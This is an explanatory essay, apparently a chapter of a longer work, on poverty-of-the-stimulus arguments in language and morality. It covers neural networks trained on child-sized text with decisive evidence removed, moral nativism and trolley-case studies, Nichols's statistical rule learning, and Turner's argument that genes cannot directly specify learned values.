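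Legate and Yang went through all 56 recordings of Nina and found 14 decisive questions in 46,499 adult sentences. The one recording that Pullum and Scholz used contained more of them than any other. For another child, Adam, Legate and Yang found 4 in 20,372 sentences. None of these 18 was a yes/no question like Chomsky's example. Brian MacWhinney found one question of that kind when he searched about three million utterances to children.

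To judge whether this is enough, Legate and Yang looked for something else that children learn at about the same age. English-speaking children leave out the subjects of sentences until around their third birthday. Many linguists think they learn to include them by hearing sentences such as "There's a dog outside", where "there" only fills the subject's place. Such sentences make up about 1.2% of what adults say to children. Children learning German and Dutch learn a word-order rule at about the same age, and the decisive evidence for it is also about 1.2% of what they hear. French children learn a different rule by 18 months, from evidence that makes up 7%. Decisive questions make up only 0.03% of the sentences in Nina's recordings, about one-fortieth of the 1.2% that seems normal for something learned by age three.

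The two sides' numbers are closer than they seem. At the rate in Nina's recordings, 2.5 million utterances would contain about 750 decisive questions, which matches Pullum and Scholz's conservative estimate. The 1.2% yardstick implies that a child needs about 30,000. The two sides therefore disagree about how much a learner can learn from 750 examples.

Counting the decisive questions children hear can't show how many they need, because the count leaves out indirect evidence. With enough indirect evidence, a child might need only a handful of decisive questions, or none. To find out how much indirect evidence helps, a researcher would have to study a learner that never encountered a decisive question. Nobody can raise a child that way, but it is easy to train a neural network on data with those questions removed.

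### Networks trained on a child's share of words

A neural language model is a network that learns to predict the next word of a text. Yang and colleagues trained several kinds on English and tested them on POSH-Bench, a set of sentence pairs covering four patterns that linguists have used in poverty of the stimulus arguments:

| Pattern | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Question formation | "Will the man who did read the book leave?" | "Did the man who read the book will leave?" |
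| Islands | "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" | "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" |
| Binding | "The boy said the girl likes herself." | "The boy said the girl likes himself." |
| "Wanna" | "When do you wanna laugh?" | "Who do you wanna laugh?" |

An island is a part of a sentence, such as "after seeing", that a question word outside it can't be linked to. Binding concerns which person a word like "herself" refers to. The "wanna" pattern is that English speakers don't shorten "want to" to "wanna" in "Who do you want to laugh?", although the full sentence is fine.

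Estimates of how much a child hears by the age of five range from 6 to 60 million words. Yang and colleagues therefore built collections of 10, 30 and 50 million words, and one of 100 million to represent early adolescence. About three quarters of the text in the three smaller collections was transcribed speech, including speech to children, conversations between adults, and film and television subtitles. The rest was mostly children's stories, older books and an encyclopedia in simple English.

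They then made two versions of each of the smaller collections. In one, they deleted all the direct evidence they could identify, which amounted to 0.22% of sentences for question formation and 0.067% for binding. They could identify no direct evidence for the other two patterns. They deliberately made the filter broad, so it also removed some sentences that weren't direct evidence. When they checked 1,000 of the remaining sentences most likely to contain direct evidence for each pattern, they found none for question formation and six cases for binding. In the other version, they put direct evidence back at its natural rate.

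The main networks were transformers, the type behind today's chatbots, though these were tiny by comparison. As a baseline, Yang and colleagues also trained a model that only counts sequences of up to five words. A model got a pair right if it gave the acceptable sentence a higher probability per word, so guessing would score 50%. There were nine subtypes, with 500 pairs each. The percentages of correct answers include these:

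| Pattern | Transformer, 10M words, no direct evidence | Transformer, 50M, no direct evidence | Transformer, 50M, direct evidence restored | Transformer, 100M, unfiltered | Word counts, 50M, no direct evidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Islands | 68.2 | 72.2 | 76.2 | 81.5 | 61.4 |
| Question formation | 55.7 | 53.8 | 54.1 | 51.9 | 56.9 |
| Binding | 52.8 | 65.1 | 62.1 | 73.1 | 43.1 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 84.9 | 75.2 | 92.1 | 74.6 |
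| Average | 63.6 | 69.0 | 66.9 | 74.7 | 59.0 |

After training on 10 million words with no direct evidence of the four patterns, the transformers scored significantly above chance on all of them. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time, did so less reliably. Yang and colleagues take the transformers' results as evidence against the claim that a learner needs an innate grammar to learn these rules from such data.

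But even a simple model can beat chance. The counting model cannot represent a phrase inside another phrase, yet it averaged 60.4% at 10 million words, only about three points behind the transformer. It did better than the transformer on question formation, where the transformer's score fell slightly with more text and by 100 million words was no longer distinguishable from guessing. Question formation is the most famous example in the debate, and these networks provide almost no evidence that a child could learn the rule from indirect evidence. Tests of preference models need a similar baseline. If a preference model agrees with human judges 60% of the time, it matters whether a rule that always picks the longer answer would do as well.

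The binding scores are better evidence, but part of the improvement could come from a shortcut. In "The boy said the girl likes herself", matching "herself" to the nearest noun gives the right answer. At 50 million words, the transformer got 80% of pairs like this right. In the other binding subtype, the shortcut fails on sentences such as "Anna said that the man who met the girl admires himself". The transformer scored 50% on that subtype at 50 million words and only 55% at 100 million.

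Islands are probably the transformer's strongest result, though an uneven one. After training on 50 million words without direct evidence, it got 91% on islands like "after seeing" but only 42% on islands inside a relative clause, as in "What did Ruth who helped like the girl?" Results also depend on the scoring method. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chang and colleagues in which networks trained on 10 to 100 million words failed to learn two of the three kinds of island under a stricter test.

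### What restoring the direct evidence did

Putting the direct evidence back had no consistent effect. At 50 million words, it lowered the transformer's average by two points. Yang and colleagues suggest that decisive sentences tend to be long and complicated, so a text without them may be easier to learn from.

The comparison doesn't settle whether it matters how many decisive questions children hear. The transformer didn't learn question formation in either condition, so the results can't show whether direct evidence would help a learner that was able to use it. Direct evidence may not matter for islands and binding, since the transformer learned something about both without it.

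This result bears on Pullum and Scholz's challenge. The 50-million-word collection has about 6.6 million sentences, so at the natural rate it contained up to 14,000 decisive questions, almost twice their higher estimate of what a three-year-old hears. That was not enough for the small transformer. If far fewer are enough for children, they have something that a small transformer lacks.

Models trained on the child-like collections generally did better than those trained on the same amount of Wikipedia, most of all on "wanna", a word that encyclopedias rarely use. On question formation, the Wikipedia models did better, scoring 58.7% against 53.8% when trained on 50 million words, though both scores are far below children's performance.

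### Giving the network a head start

If children bring something extra to grammar learning, perhaps a designer could add it to a neural network. Yang and colleagues tried three additions with the smallest transformer, trained on 10 million words without direct evidence.

They trained one network on an artificial language of matching brackets before training it on English. Brackets nest inside each other as phrases do, so this might prepare the network for nested phrases without teaching it any rule of English. A more direct method used the grammatical tree of each training sentence, produced by separate software. When a transformer predicts a word, it gives more weight to some earlier words than to others, and this method pushed those weights to follow the tree. The last method imitated a young child's limited memory. It penalised the network for relying on distant words, then reduced the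 penalty by 40% after each pass through the text, so that about 1% of the original penalty remained by the tenth pass.

On three broader tests of English grammar, the trees helped most, followed by the memory limit. On the four poverty of the stimulus patterns, the gains were smaller and less consistent, and no addition helped with all four. The trees helped with question formation and binding but not with islands. The brackets and memory limit together helped with islands.

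This result is a problem for a simple version of either position. The network with trees had a strong prior specific to grammar, yet it did not reach children's level. That doesn't refute nativism, because the innate grammar that linguists propose isn't a set of ready-made trees for every sentence, and Yang and colleagues tried only one way of building in each bias. But it does show that adding domain-specific structure isn't enough unless the structure is the right one and in a form the learner can use.

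*Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023) starts with a prior that is already known to work. A Bayesian model with strong assumptions can learn a small artificial language from a few examples but becomes unmanageable on real English, which a neural network can handle if it is given a great many examples. To combine the two, McCoy and Griffiths used the Bayesian model's prior to generate many artificial languages. They trained a network on one language after another, each time adjusting the network's starting point so that it would learn the next one faster. The network then learned new artificial languages from a few examples, much as the Bayesian model does. It also learned parts of English grammar from ordinary text, and handled recursion, the nesting of phrases inside phrases of the same kind, better than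 a standard network. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (2026) is a formal response to the paper.

This network acquired a domain-specific prior by training on practice languages, without anyone writing a rule of grammar into it. McCoy and Griffiths still chose the prior, because they chose the Bayesian model that generated those languages.

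### What a network's failure shows

Some of the clearest failures of language models concern exceptions to grammatical rules. English speakers reject "What did Mary cook and Tom eat soup?", because the question word is linked to only one half of a pair joined by "and". They accept "What did Mary cook and Tom eat?", where it is linked to both. They also accept "Which letter did you burn without reading?", although "without reading" is normally an island. Lan, Chemla and Katzir's *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* found that the models it tested had not learned exceptions like these, although other researchers had reported that such models handle ordinary islands well.

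Lan and colleagues see neural networks as a way around an old weakness in the argument: nobody could say what conclusions a child's evidence supports. If a capable learner without innate grammar fails to learn the grammar from the same sentences, that suggests the evidence is too poor and that children have something the network doesn't.

A network's failure to learn a rule is weaker evidence than a success, because a different network, or the same one trained differently, might learn it. A single network that learns the rule from a child's data, without built-in grammar, is enough to prove that built-in grammar isn't necessary. Research on question formation shows how much the training matters. Yang and colleagues report that early networks, trained to turn statements into questions, mostly failed unless they had some built-in structure. Later networks did better when researchers trained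 them to predict words instead, trained them for much longer, or gave them information about what the sentences meant. Most of these successes were on artificial data, so they don't yet show whether children need built-in grammar.

Information about meaning may be especially important, since a child usually has some idea of what an adult is talking about, and a network trained only on text does not. But blind children learn to speak, so vision can't be essential.

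### Learning at all and learning from little

Networks do learn these patterns when they are given enough text. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has the same design as Yang and colleagues' larger transformers but learned from 40 gigabytes of text, or several billion words. It scored 79% on question formation and 95% on islands. GPT-5.4, a far larger model, scored more than 90% on all nine subtypes when asked which sentence was grammatical. These models are strong evidence against the claim that, without an innate grammar, no number of sentences is enough to learn the rules of English.

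Children do it with much less. Comparisons are rough, because researchers usually get children to say something or act out a sentence, rather than choose between two sentences, but the gap is large:

| Pattern | Children, earlier | Children, later | Transformer, 50M words, no direct evidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Question formation | 38% (3 to 4½) | 80% (4½ to 6) | 54% |
| Binding | 58% (4 to 4½) | 89% (6 to 6½) | 65% |
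| Islands inside a relative clause | 55% (3 to 4) | 93% (4 to 5) | 42% |
| Islands like "after seeing" | 67% (3) | 78% (4) | 91% |

The 38% figure is less favorable to the network than it looks. It comes from Crain and Nakayama's younger children, who got most of their questions wrong but never by moving the first auxiliary. In the network's test, the wrong answer was always a sentence formed by moving the first auxiliary, and the network preferred it in 46% of the pairs.

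The gap means that children have some advantage over these networks, which could be innate knowledge of phrase structure, a better general method of learning, or the help they get from knowing what people mean. Even a network that matched children exactly would not show how children learn the rules, because it might have learned them differently. Experiments of this kind can show that a pattern can be learned without a built-in grammar, but researchers have to study children to find out whether they learn it that way.

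A machine that learns human values can use far more text than the words a child hears. If that text contains enough evidence about some aspect of people's values, being less efficient than a child doesn't prevent the machine from learning it. Efficiency matters more for scarce data, such as people's considered judgments about new situations, which somebody has to make one at a time.

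## Studies of how people learn moral rules

Several philosophers have argued that children acquire morality the way Chomsky said they acquire grammar, with help from innate knowledge. The comparison comes from John Rawls, who suggested in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that describing people's sense of justice might be like describing a speaker's sense of grammar. Around the end of the 1990s, Susan Dwyer, Gilbert Harman and John Mikhail developed it into a poverty of the stimulus argument. Their position is called moral nativism.

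### The case for an innate moral grammar

Dwyer's evidence came from young children. In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel began asking children about moral offences, such as hitting another child, and conventional ones, such as wearing pyjamas to school. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* reports that young children react very differently to the two. A blog post, *Poverty of Stimulus in Ethics* (2004), quotes a summary of later findings with children as young as three. Most children say that eating dessert before dinner isn't wrong for children whose families have no rule against it, but that hurting someone is wrong even where parents have no rule against it.

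Parents tell children off for both kinds of offence. Dwyer argued in 1999 that nobody had explained how children extract the moral rules from this "barrage of parental imperatives and evaluations". In *Mind Your Morals* (2008), Dwyer added that children develop the capacity for moral judgment whether or not they get much explicit instruction or grow up in a religious culture.

Harman's evidence concerned adults, many of whom judge harmful actions in line with the principle of double effect. This principle holds that causing harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good can be permissible even when causing the same harm as a means to that good would be wrong. Hardly anyone learns the principle at home or at school, and Harman thought it unclear what examples could have led people to it.

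Mikhail combined the two lines of thought, arguing first that adults' judgments follow complicated rules, then that children acquire these rules faster and more easily than their experience can explain. Martin (2012) points out in *Against the Linguistic Analogy* that the second argument depends on the first, because children cannot have acquired such rules if adults don't have them.

Nativists disagree about what is innate. Harman suspected that principles like double effect were innate. Dwyer thinks that would be "curious indeed", and looks for something more basic, such as whatever lets people see an event as an action with causes and intentions. On Dwyer's view, a child's surroundings influence which moral judgments the child makes but don't create the ability to make them.

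### Mikhail's analysis of two trolley cases

A runaway train is about to kill five men. In the Bystander case, someone can flip a switch that turns the train onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the Footbridge case, someone can throw a man off a bridge into the train's path, which will kill him but stop the train. Both actions kill one man and save five.

Mikhail (2017), in *Machine Learning and Human Cognition*, analyses the cases with act trees, which break an action into a series of events and sort these into the end, the means and the side effects. Two of the labels, battery and homicide, come from law. Battery is, roughly, harmful contact with someone who hasn't agreed to it, and homicide is killing.

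| | Bystander | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Throwing the switch, turning the train | Grabbing the man, throwing him, having the train hit him (each a battery) |
| End | Saving the five | Saving the five |
| Side effects | The train hits the man (battery), and he dies (homicide) | The man dies (homicide) |

In the Bystander case, the five are safe as soon as the train turns, before it reaches the man on the side track, so hitting him can't be what saves them. In the Footbridge case, the train hits the man first and the five are safe afterward.

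The man's death is a side effect in both cases. Even on the footbridge, the plan requires his body to stop the train, but not his death. Only the footbridge case involves intentional battery. Mikhail's *Universal moral grammar* (2007) therefore explains people's answers with two rules, a ban on intentional battery and the principle of double effect.

When Mikhail and two colleagues put these cases to 40 people, most accepted throwing the switch and most rejected throwing the man. Some were puzzled by their own answers. One wrote, "Very odd. I don't know why I chose differently".

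In *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar*, Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke (1998) report three experiments with 125 people aged 18 to 60. The participants largely agreed about which actions were permissible, but they gave widely different explanations and consistently failed to state the principles that fitted their judgments. The researchers inferred that adults don't teach these principles explicitly, and proposed that the principles develop from an innate faculty.

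The first inference is reasonable, but the proposal doesn't follow from it. People who have never had a music lesson can hear a wrong note in a tune, though few could describe the scale it violates. Scales differ between musical traditions, so listeners must have learned theirs without anybody explaining it. Railton (2017) offers a similar account of trolley cases, in which people's intuitions come from general models of actions and their consequences that they have built from experience.

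### The size of the effect

Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, put similar cases to about 5,000 visitors to a website, who came from 120 countries but mostly from English-speaking ones. Of those who saw the switch case first, 89% said turning the train was permissible, while 11% of those who saw the footbridge case first said the same about pushing the man.

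These cases also differ in other ways. Pushing the man involves touching him, and it exposes him to a new threat instead of redirecting an existing one. The researchers therefore wrote a second pair of cases, in which the person throws a switch both times and the side track loops back toward the five. In one version, the train stops because it hits a heavy man on the loop, so hitting him is the means of saving the five. In the other, a heavy object stops the train and a man happens to be standing in front of it, so hitting him is a side effect.

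This time 56% accepted the harm as a means and 72% accepted it as a side effect, so the gap shrank from 78 percentage points to 16. That is still far too large to be chance, and the researchers found the same pattern regardless of participants' sex, age, education or religion. Most participants failed to give a justification that could account for their answers. But the principle of double effect seems to explain only a small part of the difference between the switch and the footbridge.

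That matters for the poverty of the stimulus argument, because it changes what children have to learn. Almost all English speakers reject "Is the man who tall is happy?" But when 56% of people accept an action and 44% reject it, it isn't clear which group has learned the rule correctly. A nativist could say that many people have the right rule but misapply it. Without an independent way to identify the mistakes, though, that reply could explain away any result. If adults have only a weak tendency to treat means and side effects differently, much cruder learning might be enough to produce it.

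### What children hear

Unlike the grammar debate, the moral debate began with hardly any counting of what children hear. *Poverty of Stimulus in Ethics* objects that neither Dwyer nor a philosopher who had defended the argument online presented a systematic study of this. The question is whether the evidence children actually get is too poor for them to learn morality from, since nobody in this debate needs to claim that no amount of evidence would be enough. Answering that question requires knowing what evidence they get.

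The post suggests that adults may talk about hurting people differently from how they talk about breaking household rules. Prinz (2007), in *Is Morality Innate*, argues that caregivers respond differently to the two kinds of offence. For instance, a parent might point to the crying victim after one child hits another, but mention good manners when a child eats with their fingers. These different responses would partly sort the "barrage" for the child.

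Cecilia Heyes notes that children can learn from adults who aren't trying to teach them anything, because adults reveal their moral views through their emotional reactions and choice of words. Sterelny's *Moral Nativism* (2010) adds that adults organise the environment in which the next generation learns. Children in a playgroup with rules about taking turns and an adult who settles quarrels get far more relevant evidence than they would by watching the world at random. Sterelny accepts that moral thinking develops reliably and is probably an adaptation, but finds no persuasive poverty of the stimulus argument for it.

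The early distinction between moral and conventional rules may also be less clear than it first appeared. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) observed that almost all the experiments had used harms that schoolchildren might commit. They asked adults about a wider range of harms, including an officer whipping a sailor, and found that people were more willing to accept the whipping if it happened three hundred years ago. So whether people think a harmful act is wrong can depend on time and custom.

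### Simple commands or a legal code

Sripada (2008), in *Nativism and moral psychology*, objected that moral rules are simple enough for children to learn in ordinary ways. Adults can tell children rules like "share your toys" and "don't hit other children", and they often do.

Mikhail replied that this badly underestimates what children know. In his view, their knowledge resembles a legal code, with principles about crimes, agreements, responsibility and excuses. He cites experiments in which three- and four-year-olds used a person's intentions to distinguish two acts with the same result. Four- and five-year-olds thought an accomplice should get a lighter punishment than the main offender. Five- and six-year-olds excused people who were mistaken about the facts but not those who were mistaken about morality. By that standard, someone who took another person's coat would be excused for thinking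 it was their own, but not for thinking that stealing was fine.

Mikhail is right that a list of commands wouldn't include these distinctions, but children hear much more than commands. A parent who says "she didn't know it was yours" or "he only did it because you told him to" is explaining an excuse or dividing up the blame. To know whether children hear enough such remarks, someone would have to count them and determine how many a child needs. The argument about yes/no questions is unresolved for the same reason.

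### Inferring a rule from its violations

Shaun Nichols, a philosopher who runs psychological experiments, accepts that children learn subtle rules from limited evidence but thinks statistical learning can explain how. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) relies on the size principle, by which each example that fits two hypotheses favours the narrower one.

Suppose a family has a rule about muddy boots on the carpet. The narrow version forbids the act of putting them there. The broad version forbids allowing that outcome, so it also covers a child who walks past someone else's boots without moving them. If half of the ways to break the broad rule are acts, each reported violation that is an act doubles the odds in favour of the narrow rule.

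In the experiments, adults read about violations of unfamiliar rules and then judged whether each rule also covered new cases, such as someone who merely allowed the forbidden outcome. According to May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, people tend to assume a rule covers only acts unless they learn explicitly that it also forbids allowing the outcome.

Children's experience seems to favour the narrow reading. According to May, recorded conversations with children suggest that adults often tell a child only what that child should or shouldn't do. A child who hears "don't break promises" many times but never "don't let other people break promises" therefore has some evidence that the rule is about the child's own promises.

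The strength of that evidence depends on why adults don't mention other people's promises. Three-year-olds can rarely stop anybody from breaking a promise, so a parent who believed in the broad rule might never have occasion to mention it. In that case, the parent's silence isn't evidence against the broad rule. Silence is better evidence when small children can easily prevent the outcome, such as a tap being left running. If the rule were broad, a child who walked past the running tap would be violating the rule, and an adult who saw this would probably say something.

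In *Rational rules* (2021), Nichols extends this approach to other features of morality. For example, a rule against making a classmate cry on purpose is narrower than a rule against doing anything that you know will make a classmate cry. A learner who hears only about deliberate cases should therefore prefer the narrow rule, which permits some harmful side effects. This offers a way to explain the principle of double effect without assuming that it is innate or that anyone teaches it.

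May warns that many moral rules are broad. People often wrong each other by failing to act or by causing side effects, as when they don't repay a debt, forget a birthday or don't wash the dishes. Nichols can account for these rules if children hear about such failures, but he has to explain broad and narrow rules with the same method.

### Learning what rules are usually like

The size principle can't fully explain the preference for rules about acts. Nichols and colleagues found that one example of a deliberate violation was enough for people to conclude that a rule was about acts. In the boots case, one example shifts the odds by only 2 to 1. The participants must already have expected rules to be about acts, and nativists can say that this expectation is innate.

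In *Moral Empiricism and the Bias for Act-Based Rules* (2017), Alisabeth Ayars and Nichols tested whether people could have learned this bias. They used an idea from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose you open several bags of marbles and find that each bag contains only one colour. When you draw a red marble from a new bag, you will expect the rest to be red too. Goodman called this kind of general knowledge about bags an overhypothesis. It lets you infer the colour of the rest of the bag from a single marble.

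Ayars and Nichols taught some adults three rules that forbade only acts, and others three rules that also forbade allowing an outcome. Everyone then learned a new rule from examples. People who had learned the broader rules were more likely to think the new rule also forbade allowing the outcome, and three broader rules had a stronger effect than one. So a few minutes of training can weaken the preference for interpreting a new rule as forbidding only acts, which looks like a fixed part of moral thinking. This makes it more plausible that the preference comes from experience, although an innate preference could also be flexible.

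Nichols similarly explains why people usually assume that an action is permitted unless a rule forbids it. Mikhail attributes this assumption to the innate moral grammar. But if a babysitter says "no shoes on the sofa and no biscuits after eight", children who assume that she is trying to tell them what they need to know can infer that everything else is allowed. Nichols found that adults who learned an unfamiliar set of rules as a list of permissions tended to infer that anything not on the list was forbidden.

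Nichols also proposes an explanation for why people think some rules apply everywhere. May retells his example of an Australian child who learns that July is in winter, then sees films in which July is in summer. The child can conclude that both are right, for different places. Similarly, if people agree that stealing is wrong but disagree about marrying cousins, a learner can infer that the rule about cousins depends on where people live. This could explain part of the distinction that Dwyer thought children couldn't have learned from their parents. But a three-year-old has met few families and seen few disagreements over rules about dessert, so the explanation works better for older children.

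### Mikhail's objections to Nichols

Mikhail admires the book but thinks it fails to answer the nativists. He objects, among other things, that Nichols's learner starts with too much. It already has the concepts of agent, intention, cause and wrongness, and a list of possible rules to choose from.

Nichols admits that the book doesn't explain where these concepts come from. He can reply that most of them aren't specifically moral. Children need the concepts of agent, intention and cause to understand why someone went to the fridge, and Dwyer accepts that recognising agents and understanding minds have many uses besides morality. The concept of wrongness is harder to explain. A child whose father shouts when she hits her brother could conclude that her father dislikes noise. To treat the shouting as evidence of a rule, she must already expect there to be rules, and Nichols's statistics don't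 explain that expectation. The list of candidate rules raises the same difficulty as the list of candidate grammars in Perfors and colleagues' test.

Mikhail also objects that Nichols shows only how children could learn a rule, not that they do learn it that way. He says nativists usually claim that learning is improbable given the facts of moral development, not that it is logically impossible. Mikhail describes what Nichols has shown fairly, but his own argument for nativism relies on the claim that no known kind of learning could produce what children know. Showing that a known kind of learning could produce it weakens that argument, even without proof that children learn that way.

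The most serious objection is that Nichols explains too little. Mikhail's list of what all normal children come to know includes self-defence, provocation, fraud, negligence and the duty to rescue. Whether someone who leaves a ladder against a wall is negligent depends on how likely it was to fall and how easily they could have moved it. The contrast between acts and outcomes doesn't settle this, because the learner has to compare what the person did with what they could have done.

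Nichols could answer that children acquire these ideas slowly and hear arguments about them for years, such as "he started it" for provocation and "you should have looked where you were going" for negligence. The size principle is also only one of the learning methods he discusses. But he has tested his methods on a handful of simple rules, and until someone shows that they also work for rules like those about negligence, Mikhail can reasonably say that the hardest part of morality remains unexplained.

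### Differences between cultures and between people

Children also learn different moralities in different places. Rebecca Saxe, a cognitive scientist, describes a story in which Mike can get to a wedding on time only if he steals a bus ticket from a well-dressed stranger, who could easily buy another. Most American adults and children say he shouldn't take it. In Mysore, in southern India, 85% of adults and 98% of children say he should.

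People in both places can know that stealing is wrong and that it is bad to miss the wedding, yet disagree about which matters more. Nativists allow for this kind of variation. Dwyer expects children to acquire different moral grammars in different communities, just as they acquire different languages. The innate part would limit which moralities a child can learn. To test this claim, a researcher would need to know which moralities it rules out, just as linguists can name rules for forming questions that they think no language has.

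Some patterns appear in more than one culture. Russian speakers, like English speakers, judged harm more harshly when it came from an action, when it was a means to an end and when it involved physical contact, although the Russian speakers avoided extreme answers more often. But different societies could teach the same distinctions because they face similar problems. For instance, a rule against hitting is easier to enforce everywhere than a rule against failing to prevent hitting.

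Martin argues that the trolley research also leaves out an important influence on moral judgment, the identity of the people involved. Men and women answer some cases differently, and people favour the young, their relatives and members of their own group. An analysis based only on causes, intentions and battery predicts none of this. Martin concludes that either Mikhail has the wrong list of innate rules or a grammar is the wrong model for moral judgment. Mikhail could add rules about family and age to the grammar, but each addition would make it look more like a record of people's judgments and less like an explanation.

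### Learning whose welfare counts

*Learning a Commonsense Moral Theory* (2017), by Max Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum, presents a computational model of how children might learn such priorities. The learner sees a few people make choices that help some individuals at the expense of others. It assumes that each person gives a certain weight to their own welfare and to that of relatives, friends, group members and strangers, and it uses Bayesian inference to estimate these weights from the choices.

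A few choices by one person are consistent with many combinations of weights. To narrow these down, the learner assumes that the weights follow from more abstract principles, such as giving all relatives similar importance, and that people in the same group tend to have similar values. If an aunt gives up her weekend to help a cousin, the learner can infer something about how she and others in the family would treat other relatives. As with the bags of marbles, what the learner has found out about people in general makes each new observation more informative.

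The learner must also decide what it values. In the model, it adopts values close to those of the people it cares about, and adjusts its principles to fit its own attachments. A child who comes to love someone from another group may therefore start to give that whole group more weight. May describes a real change of this kind, in which many Americans became more accepting of gay people after a relative or friend came out. They had to reconcile their love for that person with their disapproval of gay people, and many gave up the disapproval. Hearing more examples of violations wouldn't produce this sort of change.

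The simulations show that a learner with these assumptions can use a few observations to make judgments about people it has not observed, but they don't show that children make these assumptions. The model also has a good deal of domain-specific structure, because its designers decided in advance that moral choices are trade-offs between people's welfare and that relationships such as kinship matter. A rule against harmless lies would not fit easily into this scheme. However, the learner gets the weights from experience, so the same learner can acquire one morality in Mysore and another in Boston.

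### What adults can reveal about children

Nichols and Mikhail both base much of their case on adults, who have spent decades learning moral rules. When an adult assumes that a new rule covers only acts, the assumption could be innate or could come from the rules the adult already knows. Experiments like those of Ayars and Nichols can show that people are able to revise the assumption and respond to the right kind of evidence, but not how the assumption arose. A three-year-old also has a worse memory and less patience than an adult, and has to pick out violations from everyday life without an experimenter to list them.

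Some evidence suggests that young children can use the size principle. In word-learning experiments that Fei Xu and Tenenbaum published in 2007, preschoolers who heard a new word applied to three Dalmatians tended to think it meant Dalmatians. When they heard it applied to only one, they were more willing to extend it to other dogs.

The evidence on moral and social rules is more mixed. In *Rational Learners and Parochial Norms* (2023), Scott Partington, Nichols and Tamar Kushnir tested adults and children. Participants saw members of unfamiliar groups break a new rule, then judged whether the rule applied to one group or to everyone. Adults and seven- to eight-year-olds took account of how the examples had been sampled. Five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everyone, whatever the examples were.

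This result is awkward for Nichols's view, because children distinguish moral from conventional rules at about three, well before the age at which they used the statistics in this experiment. The younger children may have found the task confusing, or they may use such statistics only for rules they care about. The result isn't good evidence for nativism either, because if five-year-olds assume that rules apply to everyone, they still have to learn that some rules don't.

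May suggests that AI systems could provide another test. If they failed to learn moral rules under the conditions in which children learn them, that would count against Nichols. A researcher could adapt Yang and colleagues' method for grammar by taking as much speech as a child hears, removing every remark that blames someone for allowing harm, and testing whether a network trained on the rest still distinguished causing harm from allowing it. A failure would be hard to interpret, because a network trained only on transcripts would miss the tears and raised voices from which, if Heyes is right, children learn some of their morality.

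## Arguments about what genes can specify

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share priors about each other's values that they did not learn from observation, and moral nativists believe that children are born with something like a moral grammar. If either is right, genes are the obvious candidate for passing this knowledge from one generation to the next. But in 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that genes are poorly suited to this, because people have to learn what family, fairness and status are before they can value them, and genes lay out the brain before it has learned anything.

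### The argument from inaccessible concepts

Turner's main example is the fear of death. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person's concept of death sits in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, whose fine connections are probably random at first.
2. Learning determines which neurons come to represent death. They differ from person to person, and a small child may not have the concept at all.
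3. To make people fear death directly, genes would have to build a circuit that becomes active whenever a person thinks about death. It would have to connect to the right neurons, and genes cannot fix in advance which ones those will be.
4. The senses are different. Nerves from the eye run to predictable places, so genes can build a detector for cute faces, say, attach it to those nerves and have it trigger a reward.
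5. The inborn machinery therefore probably consists of fairly simple parts, such as these detectors, the brain's general layout and its rules for learning. Most values must grow out of it through experience.

A programmer who wants a neural network to value trees has the same problem. They can't write code in advance that counts the trees the network believes exist, because nobody knows which parts of the network will represent trees. If genes have a general way to locate learned concepts, engineers might be able to copy it. If they don't, and most people still come to care about their families, there must be some way to instil such values without locating the concepts first.

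Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope adds that the genome is too small to describe a brain. It has about 3 billion positions with four possible letters each, which makes 6 billion bits or 750 megabytes, while a brain has something like 100 trillion connections. But genes don't have to describe every connection, and the genome has room for a list of 1,000 values with a page of text about each, which would take up only two or three megabytes. If Turner is right, the obstacle is that the genome has no way to attach such a list to the brain.

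### Ways to reach a learned concept

Step 3 is the most doubtful, and critics have suggested several ways around it. One is that genes could exploit the places where concepts usually form. Vision develops in much the same region in most people, so the concept of a person might form at a predictable distance from it. Turner replied that people born blind also care about others, although their brains are organised very differently. One critic answered that nobody knows how the brain's physical layout relates to what it computes. Even if that is so, a nerve fibre has to end at some physical place, so the layout matters here.

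Genes might instead pick out a concept by example. They could encode ten crude pictures of trees, and some process in the developed brain could then find the neurons that respond most strongly to all ten. Death could similarly be specified as whatever follows severe illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves others powerless. But illness and powerlessness are learned concepts too, so genes would have to locate those first. Adults also often have to explain to children that death isn't a long sleep, which would be odd if an inborn fear were ready to attach to the concept. And even without such a fear, people have reason to dislike death, since dying would stop them getting almost anything else they want.

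A cruder method certainly works in birds. Newly hatched chicks follow large moving things that stay close by. These are normally their parents, whom the chicks later learn to recognise, but a chick that hatches beside a human may follow the human. The inborn detector works without a concept of a parent because, in a chick's normal surroundings, a simple cue and the right object nearly always go together.

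The body supplies more cues. Animals regulated hunger and responded to injury long before they had a cortex, and the cortex learns to predict these internal states. For example, genes build the body's old alarm response, and a man learns a concept of danger that triggers it when he sees a stranger with a knife.

Turner accepts that genes can work through the senses in this way, and doubts only that they have more direct access to learned concepts. Turner first put the chance that genes have such access to several interesting concepts at 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation, and then lowered it to 3%. The last change was partly due to research that traced chicks' pecking, which the biologist Konrad Lorenz had considered inborn, to movements the embryo makes in the egg. These figures are guesses, and much of the dispute is about which routes to call "direct". If genes supply a cue and experience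 supplies the content, a weaker form of step 5 still holds. But the inborn machinery may not be very simple, because there could be hundreds of such cues.

### Shard theory

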